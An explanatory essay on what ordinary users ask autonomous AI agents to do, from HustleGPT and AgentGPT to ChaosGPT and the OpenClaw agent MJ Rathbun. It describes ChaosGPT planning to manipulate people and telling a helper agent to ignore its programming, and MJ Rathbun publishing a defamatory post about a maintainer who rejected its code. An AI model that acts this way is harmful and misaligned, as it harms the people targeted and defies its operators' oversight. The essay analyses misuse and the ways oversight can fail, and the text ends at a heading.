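# The goals ordinary users give autonomous AI agents

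## How a person gives an agent a goal, and what the goal can tell us

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes successive actions towards a goal without a new human instruction for each step. The operator, who sets up the agent and keeps it running, gives it a goal by typing the outcome they want in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. Free programs for this appeared in spring 2023, and since then anyone with a computer and a little money has been able to run one. Operators have typed in everything from "make money" to "destroy humanity", which was the goal of ChaosGPT, an agent that drew press attention in April 2023. How much harm to expect from ordinary users, as distinct from professional criminals and state groups, depends partly on how many of them really want destructive outcomes like the one given to ChaosGPT.

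A chatbot does less than an agent. According to TechTarget, a ChatGPT user prompts the model, gets a response and then has to prompt again, so there is a series of prompts but no overarching goal. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email as an example. A chatbot can help with the wording, while an agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. Sending the reply is a tool call, which is a single action an agent takes outside the conversation, such as searching the web or editing a file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

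### The Auto-GPT loop

A program called Auto-GPT made the loop familiar. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh company, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). It used OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than a language model of its own, sending text to GPT-4 and acting on the replies. OpenAI charged for this roughly by the word.

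To set up Auto-GPT, the operator typed a name for the AI, then a one-line role, then up to five goals. *Explain Auto-GPT*, a set of personal notes on version 0.2.1, reproduces the setup screens. In the notes, the name is "GPT", the role is to search and analyse information, and the only goal is to search for news about GPT-4. An operator who typed nothing got the software's default goals, which were about building a business.

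The program then wrapped those few lines in a much longer fixed text. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the full text as of 18 April 2023. It lists 19 commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing or deleting a file, running a command on the operator's own computer, starting a second agent, and doing nothing. It also advises the model to work without user assistance, criticise its own plans, and use as few steps as possible because each one costs money. The advice includes pursuing "simple strategies with no legal complications", which is about as close as the prompt comes to a guardrail, an instruction or filter meant to stop a model from carrying out a harmful request.

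After that, every round went the same way:

1. The program sent GPT-4 the standing text, the goals and a reminder of what had happened so far.
2. GPT-4 returned an answer in a fixed format, with its thoughts, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of the plan and a single command.
3. The program showed this to the operator and waited.
4. If the operator approved, the program carried out the command. This was the tool call.
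5. The result went into the next prompt, and GPT-4 wrote the next plan.

In the notes' example, a Google search has just returned a handful of articles. GPT-4 outputs a proposal to save them, a plan to pick a descriptive file name, a reminder not to clutter the disk, and a command to write a file called gpt4_news.txt. The program then waits for the operator to type "y".

GPT-4 could hold only a few thousand words at once, so the program needed some kind of memory. *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes how the program turned each step into a list of numbers, stored the lists in a database, and had GPT-4 summarise the stored steps for the next round. The explainer also describes a version in which the operator types one sentence, such as a request for a vegan chocolate recipe, and GPT-4 writes the agent's name and five goals. The goals shown in an old screenshot may be the operator's words, the developer's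 samples, or a model's elaboration of something much shorter.

### Continuous mode

The pause for approval was built into the program and did not come from the model's caution. According to an early version of *Auto-GPT*, the project's README (the introductory file that comes with the code), the operator had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action. In a later version with the same title, the operator typed "y" instead, or "y -N" to approve N commands in a row.

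Continuous mode removed the pause. An operator turned it on by adding one word to the start command, and the agent then carried out each step as soon as GPT-4 proposed it, until somebody pressed Ctrl+C. Both READMEs advise against it because the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually" authorise. AutoGPT's current user guide keeps the warning and offers an option to cap the number of unattended steps. In 2023, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental charges from OpenAI were the most pressing risk for the time being.

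How much a reader can learn about the operator from a log depends a good deal on the approval setting. With approval switched on, each "y" is a human decision, so forty in a row for increasingly harmful commands are evidence about the person who typed them. In continuous mode, the operator may have made only the initial decision to start the run, even if the log shows the same forty commands.

### What agents can reach in 2026

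Auto-GPT did few things well. In Tom's Hardware's *How To Create Your Own Auto-GPT AI Agent*, it produced a file of Raspberry Pi project ideas, but the testers called its attempt at a Windows 11 guide awful. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) cites its "limited capability for real-world engagement" as one reason to doubt its usefulness. Its successors can do more and fail less often.

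OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that dates from November 2025 and became popular in early 2026. It runs on the operator's own machine and accounts, and either a message or a timer can start it. According to Pirch and colleagues, it can work across files, email, calendars and web services, install add-on "skills" from a marketplace, and modify its own code. Setup begins with questions about the agent's name and manner, and the answers are saved in plain text files. One of these, SOUL.md, holds the operator's description of the agent's character and aims, so a goal may now look more like a character sketch than a numbered list. Pirch and colleagues point out that such files guide the model's behavior but do not enforce it.

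Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can also access files and run commands, but Pirch and colleagues distinguish them because their tools and permissions are more tightly controlled. Browser agents click through web pages and fill in forms as a person would, and the big consumer products of late 2026 can do this. ABC News reported that Meta's Muse, which opened to US adults in September, runs on a separate virtual machine and can fill out forms or negotiate for its user. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that it draws up a plan and acts once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks for actions the user has not approved.

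Dots, OpenAI's rival to Meta Muse, sits inside ChatGPT. It can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects, and it became available to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price drop on a television the user bought weeks ago and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never typed a goal about the television, so some of what an agent like this does doesn't start with a user's request.

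OpenAI's *LifeVal* tests how reliably AI handles everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3% over its 169 tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.6%, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). OpenAI has not published the full task list or the grading method, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and the company has since released newer models. Results are more uneven on harder technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

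How much a hostile goal tells us about the person who gave it depends on what the agent can do. Someone who typed "destroy humanity" into Auto-GPT in April 2023 could be fairly sure that the only result would be a charge from OpenAI. An operator who gives a hostile goal to an OpenClaw agent with a working email account has less excuse for assuming it will have no effect, at least if the goal can be accomplished by email.

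### Four readings of the same words

An operator who really did write the goal "destroy humanity" might have had any of several motives. The operator may want people to die. That is rare, but milder harmful aims are plausible, and two weeks after Auto-GPT came out Kahn was already listing fraud and cyberattacks among the possible uses of these programs. The operator may instead be curious and have set a test goal, meaning one set mainly to see what the agent will do. The goal may also be a joke. A reader of the Tom's Hardware guide commented that he had entered "Take over the world" as his only goal and that Auto-GPT had asked for a robot body and the nuclear launch codes, and he asked how to get them. Or the operator may want an audience, since a hostile goal makes at least as good a post as a harmless one. Fortune (2023) described how a man became suddenly popular after he let GPT-4 direct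 a real $100 business venture and posted the results, and suggested that others could win a following by sharing how they use such tools.

More than one reading can apply, since a person can be curious and also want views. The safety concern is demand for misuse, which means that the person wants a harmful outcome and makes some effort to get it beyond typing the words. Six signs help identify this demand, though each can be misleading.

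Effort comes first because it is part of the definition, but only some kinds of effort are evidence of malice. Installing Auto-GPT was a nuisance, and several commenters under the Tom's Hardware guide never got past the installation commands. The person who wanted recipes had to install it too, so that effort doesn't distinguish malicious users from others. Stronger evidence is giving the agent a password it needs for an attack, or opening an account for it under a false name.

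An operator's persistence after the agent fails shows whether they want the outcome or are only curious about what the agent will do. A curious operator can stop at the failure because it answers their question, while one who wants the outcome rewords the goal, switches to a model that refuses less, and tries again. Persistence should be measured by how often the operator restarts the agent, because an agent in a loop will keep retrying even if nobody wants the outcome.

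A specific victim is probably the most telling of the six. An agent can search for a former partner or a named company and send them a message, which it can't do with humanity as a whole. The operator also has something to gain from such a target. The main exception is a person who tests an agent on their own accounts, or on a friend who has agreed to it.

An operator who posts the whole run under a real name most likely wants viewers, though some harms, such as harassment, are more effective with an audience. Hiding a run suggests that the operator expects blame, but it can equally suggest embarrassment or an ordinary liking for privacy.

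Whether an operator stops the agent can also suggest what they intended. An operator who presses Ctrl+C when the agent first does something that could hurt a real person looks like an experimenter who got scared, while one who watches and lets it run does not. But letting it run is only evidence if the operator was watching, and continuous mode and timers make it easy to leave the agent unattended.

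None of these signs is enough to settle a case alone, because the chance that a person who shows one means harm also depends on how common malice is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people type a hostile goal and 20 of them mean it. Suppose also that concealment turns up in 60% of those who mean it and 5% of the rest. Then 12 of the people who conceal mean harm and 49 do not, so about four in five are harmless, even though concealment is twelve times as common among the malicious. If 200 of the 1,000 meant it, 120 of the people who conceal would mean harm and 40 would not, so three in four would be malicious.

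### The missing total

We can't work out that frequency from one vivid case. A frequency is a count divided by a total, and a news story about one alarming agent gives a count of one and no total. The same story could appear whether 500 people were running agents that month or five million, but one in 500 is a worrying rate and one in five million is close to zero.

Collecting more stories does not show how common different goals are, because the cases that reach the public are not a random sample. Journalists rarely write about an agent that compared headphones, so hostile goals will be over-represented. Operators who hide what they are doing will be under-represented. These two errors run in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the stories alone which is larger. A single case does establish that a particular use is possible and that at least one person did it.

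A star on GitHub is a bookmark, so a project's star count doesn't measure how many agents people run or how many goals they give them. Some people star programs they never install, and others install programs without starring them. One operator can also run a dozen agents, each with a different goal. *Decoding Auto-GPT* gives more than 140,000 stars for Auto-GPT, and Pirch and colleagues give more than 360,000 for OpenClaw in May 2026, but dividing the number of bad cases by either total would not show how common such cases are.

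Several kinds of evidence on ordinary users are available, and each is useful for different things. Public demonstrations, the threads and videos in which people display their own agents, show what people tried and were happy to be associated with. Case reports follow a single episode closely and sometimes include the operator's own explanation. Usage records are logs of real requests or actions that a provider holds and usually sorts into categories with a model. They can show what share of the total each use makes up, but seldom why people wanted it. Surveys can cover uses that no single provider can see, but only those that people remember and will admit to. Experiments give volunteers a chance to have a machine cheat for them and measure how many take it under controlled conditions. Interviews and posting patterns offer evidence about why people set hostile or absurd goals. Platforms'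 bans and rule changes indicate what the companies thought worth stopping.

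## What people said they tried in 2023: money, errands and paperclips

The most famous money-making goal of spring 2023 came two weeks before Auto-GPT. On 15 March, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer from Oklahoma City, told the model that it was "HustleGPT", an entrepreneurial AI with $100 to spend. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) prints the whole prompt. The model's only goal was to make the $100 grow as much and as fast as it could, "without doing anything illegal". Fall would do whatever the model told him, except manual labour, and tell it how much cash they had.

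Fall had to buy the domain name and publish pages himself because GPT-4 could not, so HustleGPT was not strictly an autonomous agent. But he had promised to follow GPT-4's choices, so he delegated much the same decisions as an Auto-GPT operator does.

Fall added the legal wording on his second attempt. In Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), he recalls trying to make ChatGPT "go rogue" while on a video call with an old friend. His first prompt described a ruthless robot with "no moral compass" and no fear of the law. The model refused, which he found funny, and he then wrote the version that became famous. He doesn't mention a victim or a scheme, and he gave up at the first refusal, so the first prompt looks much more like a joke or a test goal than demand for misuse. The refusal does make the ban on illegality harder to interpret, because Fall may have had scruples or may just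 have learned what GPT-4 would agree to.

GPT-4 proposed an ordinary business, an affiliate marketing site called Green Gadget Guru, which would earn a commission when readers bought the products it linked to. The Asia Business Daily's *What Happened When I Told GPT-4, "Here's $100, Go Make Money"* lists a budget of $8.16 for the domain name, $29 to set up the site and $40 for advertisements, with $22.84 in reserve. On 17 March, Fall added the goal of making $100,000 as soon as possible.

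The audience grew much faster than the business. Know Your Meme records 20 million views and 95,200 likes for the first tweet, and Mollman reports that Fall went from fewer than 4,000 followers to more than 96,000. Strangers offered to invest. The Asia Business Daily gives a cash balance of $7,788.84 on 18 March, while Mercury says Fall raised $1,378.84 in a single day and never took funding again. It isn't clear how the two figures fit together. Revenue reached $130, which Mercury attributes mostly to promoted tweets, so most of the money came from HustleGPT's fame rather than its eco-friendly gadgets.

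The project ended within a month. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, Fall tweeted on 12 April that it would take a back seat to his other work, and many followers accused him of grifting. The site had one blog post, surrounded by placeholder text. By then there were two rival Discord servers (group chats) for people who wanted to carry on, one run by Fall and one by a consultant who had banned him. Dupré checked some months later for *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?* and found that the site returned an error message and Fall had posted nothing since May. She could not find out whether the donations had gone into the business, but wrote that he "doesn't seem malicious".

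### The imitators

Fall's imitators are easier to count, because a software developer who had seen his tweet set up a public register of them on GitHub. The Asia Business Daily found about 70 participants there on 19 March, five of whom, including Fall, reported earning more than a dollar. *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, which the developer wrote under the name AI Co-Founded, describes the list growing from 30 to almost 90. A later copy of the register, *The HustleGPT Challenge* (jtmuller5, 2023), lists 202 ventures, of which 27, or about 13%, are marked as "money makers". To qualify, a venture needed only a screenshot or invoice for one sale or donation.

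The ventures are mostly small shops and websites selling pet supplies, T-shirts, colouring books, fitness plans and guides to using AI. None is openly criminal. The one with the most disreputable name, Cocaine Grandpa, sells test kits. About half a dozen are marked as non-profits.

These 202 goals were not independent, because participants generally typed something close to Fall's prompt and GPT-4 then helped to choose the business, according to The Asia Business Daily. GPT-4 first suggested that the register's keeper open an online shop for basketballs and jerseys, because the American college tournament was on. He turned that down and made a set of prompts for teaching people to program. The register lists a dozen ventures as eco-friendly and has more of the same kind under pets and food. GPT-4 may have kept giving the same answer, or people may have been copying Fall.

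The register is decent evidence that a couple of hundred people would publicly ask an AI to make them money legally after seeing Fall become famous for it. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have typed if they had never heard of Fall. It provides no evidence about people who wanted to make money illegally, because the prompt that participants copied ruled that out.

### A goal that came with the software

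One of the 202 ventures is EntrepreneurGPT, which jtmuller5 describes as "Autonomous GPT-4". The Twitter account listed beside it is @SigGravitas. Auto-GPT's README of 9 April, *Auto-GPT*, gives the same account for the program's developer and calls him the creator of Entrepreneur-GPT. Auto-GPT therefore seems to have started as part of the HustleGPT craze, or at least in close connection with it. The README describes it as a program that runs businesses "to increase net worth".

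Auto-GPT's setup screens also used making money as an example. In the version that *Explain Auto-GPT* reproduces, the example name was "Entrepreneur-GPT" and the example role was an AI that runs businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". The three example goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage multiple businesses.

A log that reads "increase net worth" could therefore come from a person who wanted money, a person who copied the example because they had to type something, or a person who accepted the defaults to see the program run. The text sent to GPT-4 could be identical in all three cases. *AutoGPT's Prompt*, for example, describes a run by a user who was curious about what the program sent to GPT-4 and captured the text. The goals in it are exactly the three from the setup screen. Anyone who sorted that run by its goals would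 classify it as an attempt to get rich and gain followers, but the user was trying to see how the software worked.

Examples probably also influence people who write their own goals, and a program advertised as a business manager will attract people who want one. This makes "make money" weak evidence of spontaneous demand, and a high share of money goals among Auto-GPT runs would mostly reflect what the program displayed. It is still some evidence, because people do want money and Fall typed his goal before Auto-GPT's defaults existed.

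Goals that depart from the examples are more informative. In a blog post titled *Auto-GPT*, one user describes several runs. The first goal, picking investments for a portfolio, was still fairly close to the sample. The agent kept trying to download the same Forbes article, and on a second attempt it repeatedly chose the command to do nothing. The user then asked for a dinner-party menu with a grocery list, and finally for one simple, healthy recipe. After searching the same site a few times, the agent recommended Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work. The user was simplifying the goal until Auto-GPT could manage it, so even goals in a person's own words partly reflect what the software could do.

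New Atlas' *The insane promise* described similar Twitter posts from that spring, when Auto-GPT was about a month old. Some people posted what they called whole websites, which consisted of a contact form on a coloured background. David Steen had an agent swap one cryptocurrency for another. Joshua Browder reported that he had given Auto-GPT access to his bank, credit report and email, and that it had saved him $217.85, largely by cancelling subscriptions and asking for refunds. Browder was the chief executive of DoNotPay, whose app he was using. New Atlas suspected that the app, not Auto-GPT, had done most of this, and called the thread fine marketing.

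The New Atlas reporter's own goals were errands. He asked for five easy campfire songs, a birthday card, technology stories to write about, and help with a social media account. The songs were the most successful. The agent found them, saved the lyrics and chords in files, and then looked for more songs until he stopped it. By then it had made 94 requests to OpenAI, which cost about 45 cents. The birthday card consisted of the text he had supplied and three short bullet points. None of these goals would interest anyone who studies misuse, and we would probably never have heard of them if he had not been writing an article about Auto-GPT.

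### AgentGPT's hundred thousand users

AgentGPT put the same kind of loop on a web page, so people could use it without installing anything. The code dates from 7 April 2023, according to *AgentGPT* (2023) by Reworkd, the company its founders set up. The venture capital firm Decibel interviewed two of the founders, Asim Shrestha and Adam Watkins, for its own *AgentGPT*. Watkins said more than 100,000 people used AgentGPT in the first week. After two and a half months, the founders reported more than 10,000 daily users and an OpenAI bill of about $1,000 a day. That is at most about ten cents per user per day, which suggests short runs, although some people may have been paying OpenAI through their own accounts.

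Shrestha said consumers and businesses used AgentGPT for market research, analysis and travel planning. Watkins was backpacking around Europe when the site took off and had no time to plan, so he asked AgentGPT what he could see in Berlin between 5 pm and 10 pm. The founders ran the service, so they were better placed to know how people used it than someone scrolling through Twitter. But they were also talking to investors about a product they hoped to sell, so they were unlikely to bring up its most embarrassing uses.

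Their list also resembles the sample goals on their own site. A tool directory, *Reworkd AI AgentGPT*, lists these as a report on Nike, a trip to Hawaii, and a study plan for a history exam. It presents all three as things AgentGPT is used for, so a sample can become a reported use even if nobody wanted that task done. ChatSpire, apparently a rebranded copy of AgentGPT, has the Hawaii and history exam samples and a third called "HustleGPT", a report on how to scale up an education start-up.

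Auto-GPT's sample goals were about money, and people associate it with money. AgentGPT's samples included a company report and a holiday, and its founders talked about market research and travel. We would expect this overlap if samples influence what people type, but also if the founders picked samples they already knew people wanted. Testing which explanation is right would require showing different samples to different users and comparing the goals they enter.

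Some early users were clearly testing the agents. Weights & Biases' *A Fun AutoGPT App*, from 12 April, describes giving AgentGPT the goals of winning a hackathon and coding FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise. Heavy demand on the service stopped the hackathon attempt partway.

Reworkd does not seem to have published a count of the goals people gave AgentGPT, so we can't say what share of its first 100,000 users wanted a holiday, a joke or a weapon. A count would have been harder to make for Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, a similar program that a venture capitalist wrote at about the same time. Both ran on each operator's own computer and sent the text to OpenAI, so their developers had no obvious central log. Providers have since published figures on how people use newer systems, but we can't use those figures to infer what people wanted in April 2023.

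AgentGPT did not last as a general product. TheNote's *After AgentGPT's success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents* says that the founders quickly found general agents too broad, and that their company, Reworkd, turned to collecting data from websites. It also says AgentGPT reached 100,000 daily users within a week, which differs from Watkins's account. Y Combinator, whose start-up programme Reworkd joined in summer 2023, describes the new business in its profile *Reworkd* and mentions more than a million users across "previous agent products".

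It's unclear exactly when work on AgentGPT stopped. Reworkd was still changing the code in July 2024. TinyCommand's *TinyAgents vs AgentGPT*, a competitor's page, calls the project archived, while TechTarget's *What is AgentGPT?* says Reworkd still maintains it, and neither gives a date. Reworkd's founders knew more than anyone about what AgentGPT's users wanted, and they chose to build something else. Perhaps no single consumer goal was popular enough to support a company, but the cost of running the service and the unreliability of agents in 2023 would explain the decision about as well.

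### Paperclips and world hunger

People also gave agents goals they didn't want carried out. In Auto-GPT's first weeks, a commenter on an online essay about AI agents wrote that people were in the project's Discord voice chat at practically all hours, streaming their attempts to set up the program, and that their most common trial task was "make paperclips".

The joke comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. A machine far more intelligent than people has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to anyone, but it never has a reason to stop, because more metal and energy always mean more paperclips. It also has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually it turns the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and the means of making them. The thought experiment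 is meant to show that a goal can be catastrophic without being malicious, if the machine is capable enough and the goal leaves out everything else that people care about.

Users who typed "make paperclips" into Auto-GPT were giving a real agent the goal that ends the world in the story. ChaosGPT's operator, by contrast, asked for destruction outright. Most of the paperclip users had heard about AI risk and wanted to see what the program would do, though it had trouble with tasks as simple as finding a recipe. The goal is awkward to classify because most of them were trying neither to manufacture paperclips nor to cause a catastrophe.

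We can't tell from this comment how common the goal was, because the commenter gave no count and did not say how long they had been listening. People who stream themselves installing experimental software are an unusual group, and many of them would have known the story. The commenter was writing for readers who knew it too, and was probably more likely to notice and remember paperclips than a request for stock tips. Another commenter wrote that everyone tries paperclips on their first run, but may have been repeating the first one. It seems safe to conclude that paperclips were a running joke among enthusiasts, but we don't know whether they were the most common test goal among Auto-GPT users in general.

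There is even less evidence that people gave agents grand benevolent goals. The same essay mentions a promoter on Twitter who told people that they could give Auto-GPT a goal like ending world hunger, but this doesn't show that anyone ran it with such a goal. The essay also suggests examples of its own, such as stopping climate change. The HustleGPT register has a better case in Let AI Try, a non-profit for letting AI "try to solve the world's problems", whose founder had gone as far as setting up a website.

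An operator who asks an agent to end hunger may be sincere or may be testing how it handles an impossible goal, and neither motive involves misuse. Any danger would come from the agent finding a terrible way to meet the goal. Two commenters under the essay roughly tested this by describing an AI assistant that is asked to end cancer and does so by killing all life on Earth, then asking a model whether the assistant had satisfied the request. One asked GPT-3 four times and scored two of the answers as technically yes. The other got four answers from GPT-4 and had GPT-4 reduce each to a yes or a no, and all four were no. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is only eight answers to one question, and the models were judging a plan rather than carrying one out.

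### What people chose to post

We know about almost all of these goals because people chose to publicize them, and they had reasons to. Fall gained more than 90,000 followers, and Browder got publicity for his company. The essay on agents notes that strikingly few people were bragging about results, which would make sense if most runs ended in a loop.

Fall's first prompt shows how a harmful goal can stay out of sight. The tweet with 20 million views shows the law-abiding prompt, and the lawless first one is known because Fall later told an interviewer about it. He was comfortable doing so because it had been a joke and had come to nothing, and he would probably have kept quiet if he had meant it.

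The public posts therefore can't set an upper limit on misuse. If 1% of AgentGPT's first 100,000 users had typed a harmful goal and meant it, that would be 1,000 people. Fall's thread, the register and the founders' interview could all read exactly as they do now whether the number was 1,000 or ten.

The posts show that the agents performed badly, and an agent that could not design a birthday card was unlikely to be much help with a fraud. A harmful goal enters the public record only if the operator wants it seen or someone else notices what the agent did.

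## Case reports of agents turned against people: ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun

The two best-known cases of agents turned against people are ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun. ChaosGPT became known because its operator wanted an audience and posted a video in April 2023. MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent whose operator had set it up to fix bugs in scientific software. It became news in February 2026 because the software developer it had attacked wrote about it.

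### ChaosGPT's five goals

Know Your Meme dates the video, "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity", to 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT appeared. In the usual setup screens, the operator described the agent's role as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The five goals were destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, controlling people by manipulating them, and becoming immortal. The operator also turned on continuous mode.

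It isn't certain which model chose the steps. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, but Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) mentions GPT-3.5 only as the model for a helper agent that ChaosGPT started later. Auto-GPT itself normally used GPT-4.

Futurism reproduces the first round of output, which has the same fixed format as any other Auto-GPT run. Under "thoughts", the agent wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Its plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and then include the weapons in its long-term planning. Apart from the subject, this is much the same plan that Auto-GPT produced for people who wanted a report on headphones. Under "criticism", the agent wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents.

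The search returned a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961 and the most powerful weapon ever detonated. ChaosGPT had no way to get one. According to The Decoder, it next wrote that it needed more power first, that manipulating people was the best way to gain power, and that it should do this within the law. The concern for legality probably came from Auto-GPT's own fixed text, which advised the model to avoid legal complications.

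ChaosGPT then started a helper agent to research weapons further. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT drew up a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. This didn't work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 both pursued the goal and refused to help with it. The main agent received its role within a long set of working instructions, while the helper probably got little more than a request about deadly weapons, so a guardrail that failed for the main agent may have worked for the helper.

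The manipulation consisted of tweets. In one, ChaosGPT described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and called for their elimination. In another, it invited readers to consider what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba. When Vice looked, the account had posted two tweets, had 19 followers, and followed only OpenAI.

The video did much better, with more than 119,000 views within a week. Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, what is ChaosGPT, the AI threatening to destroy humanity* later put the figure at about 144,000. Twitter suspended the account on 20 April. The operator has never publicly explained the project or given a name. ChaosGPT found one fact about nuclear weapons that was already in the news, and otherwise achieved only publicity.

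### Stunt or proof

Most of the signs of intent suggest a stunt. Beyond installing Auto-GPT, ChaosGPT's operator worked on a YouTube channel, a Twitter account and a video of about 25 minutes, which helped to attract an audience but not to find a bomb. No particular person was a target. In the video, the program kept trying to persuade the helper, but there is no sign that the operator reworded the goals or looked for a more obedient model.

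The remaining signs are weaker. The operator stayed anonymous, perhaps because they expected blame, but many people run YouTube channels anonymously. They also let the agent run, against the advice in Auto-GPT's README. But an operator who was watching would have seen little to stop, because the agent searched Google and failed to recruit an assistant.

A member of Auto-GPT's Discord server posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", and Vice's reporter disagreed. Futurism was relieved that the program had done so badly but still called the experiment worrying, mostly because of the human motives behind it, which the article doesn't specify. The five goals are the main evidence for a sinister motive, but a person who wanted views would have typed them too.

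A better reason to worry about ChaosGPT is that within a week of a free agent's release, somebody told it to destroy humanity. If enough people have agents, somebody will always give one that goal, whether as a joke, for attention or seriously. The agent receives the same words in each case, so one that was able to carry out the goal might do so even if the user was joking. We therefore can't keep powerful agents safe by relying on people never to give them such goals.

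ChaosGPT proves the first step of this argument, but it is much weaker evidence that people would type the same words into an agent that could succeed. Most jokers would presumably stop if they thought it might work. Some might go ahead out of carelessness or because they didn't believe the warnings, and a few people might mean it, but we can't estimate how many from one case. ChaosGPT was very probably a stunt, but it still gives developers fair reason to assume that someone will give the instruction.

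### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes matplotlib's volunteers as facing a huge volume of AI-generated code, some of which people paste in and some of which agents submit by themselves.

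MJ Rathbun's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, dates from 31 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). About ten days later the agent submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, and Shambaugh rejected it. He explains why in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about the case. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer measuring it and writing it up than making the change would have taken, because he wanted a new programmer to have the practice. The maintainers later concluded that the speedup was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

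The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then linked to the post under the rejected code, with the message "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Shambaugh says the post contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

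About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account or the full discussion. These comments were not a representative sample, but they gave him reason to think that the post had damaged his reputation with some readers. Ars Technica then published an article about the case, which it had to retract because the reporter had included quotations from Shambaugh that a separate AI tool had invented.

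The incident could have been worse for someone else. Shambaugh knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he realised at once that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he had several free hours that day to write a reply.

### The operator's statement

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, and "kind of framed this internally as a kind of social experiment". MJ Rathbun's job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also supposed to blog often about its work, so the operator could read the blog instead of answering messages.

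The operator gave very little guidance after that. MJ Rathbun set its own timers to check for mentions of its name, look for projects and reply to people. The operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as one asking what code the agent had fixed. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". This worked much like continuous mode in Auto-GPT, except that the operator turned off the approvals in conversation.

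According to the statement, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it was posted. When MJ Rathbun reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it only to "act more professional". Taken literally, one line of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the line falls between two denials, so the word "not" is probably missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologising "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh.

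The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version of this file begins with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" It also included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not stand down if it was right, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and allowed everything else.

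Nothing in the file mentions maintainers, revenge or attacks. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, because getting a model to misbehave usually takes an elaborate trick to get past its guardrails, and this was a page of plain English. In hindsight, some of the lines do fit what happened. An agent told never to back down when it is right, with little guidance on how to tell whether it is right, will probably fight a rejection.

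We can't be sure that the operator wrote those lines, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own SOUL.md and the default file encourages them to. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, and said that MJ Rathbun had been connected for some time early on to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some accounts were posting anti-human manifestos. Shambaugh noticed that several lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", contain spelling mistakes and sound like a person wrote them, while others sound like a model did.

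### Who wanted the attack?

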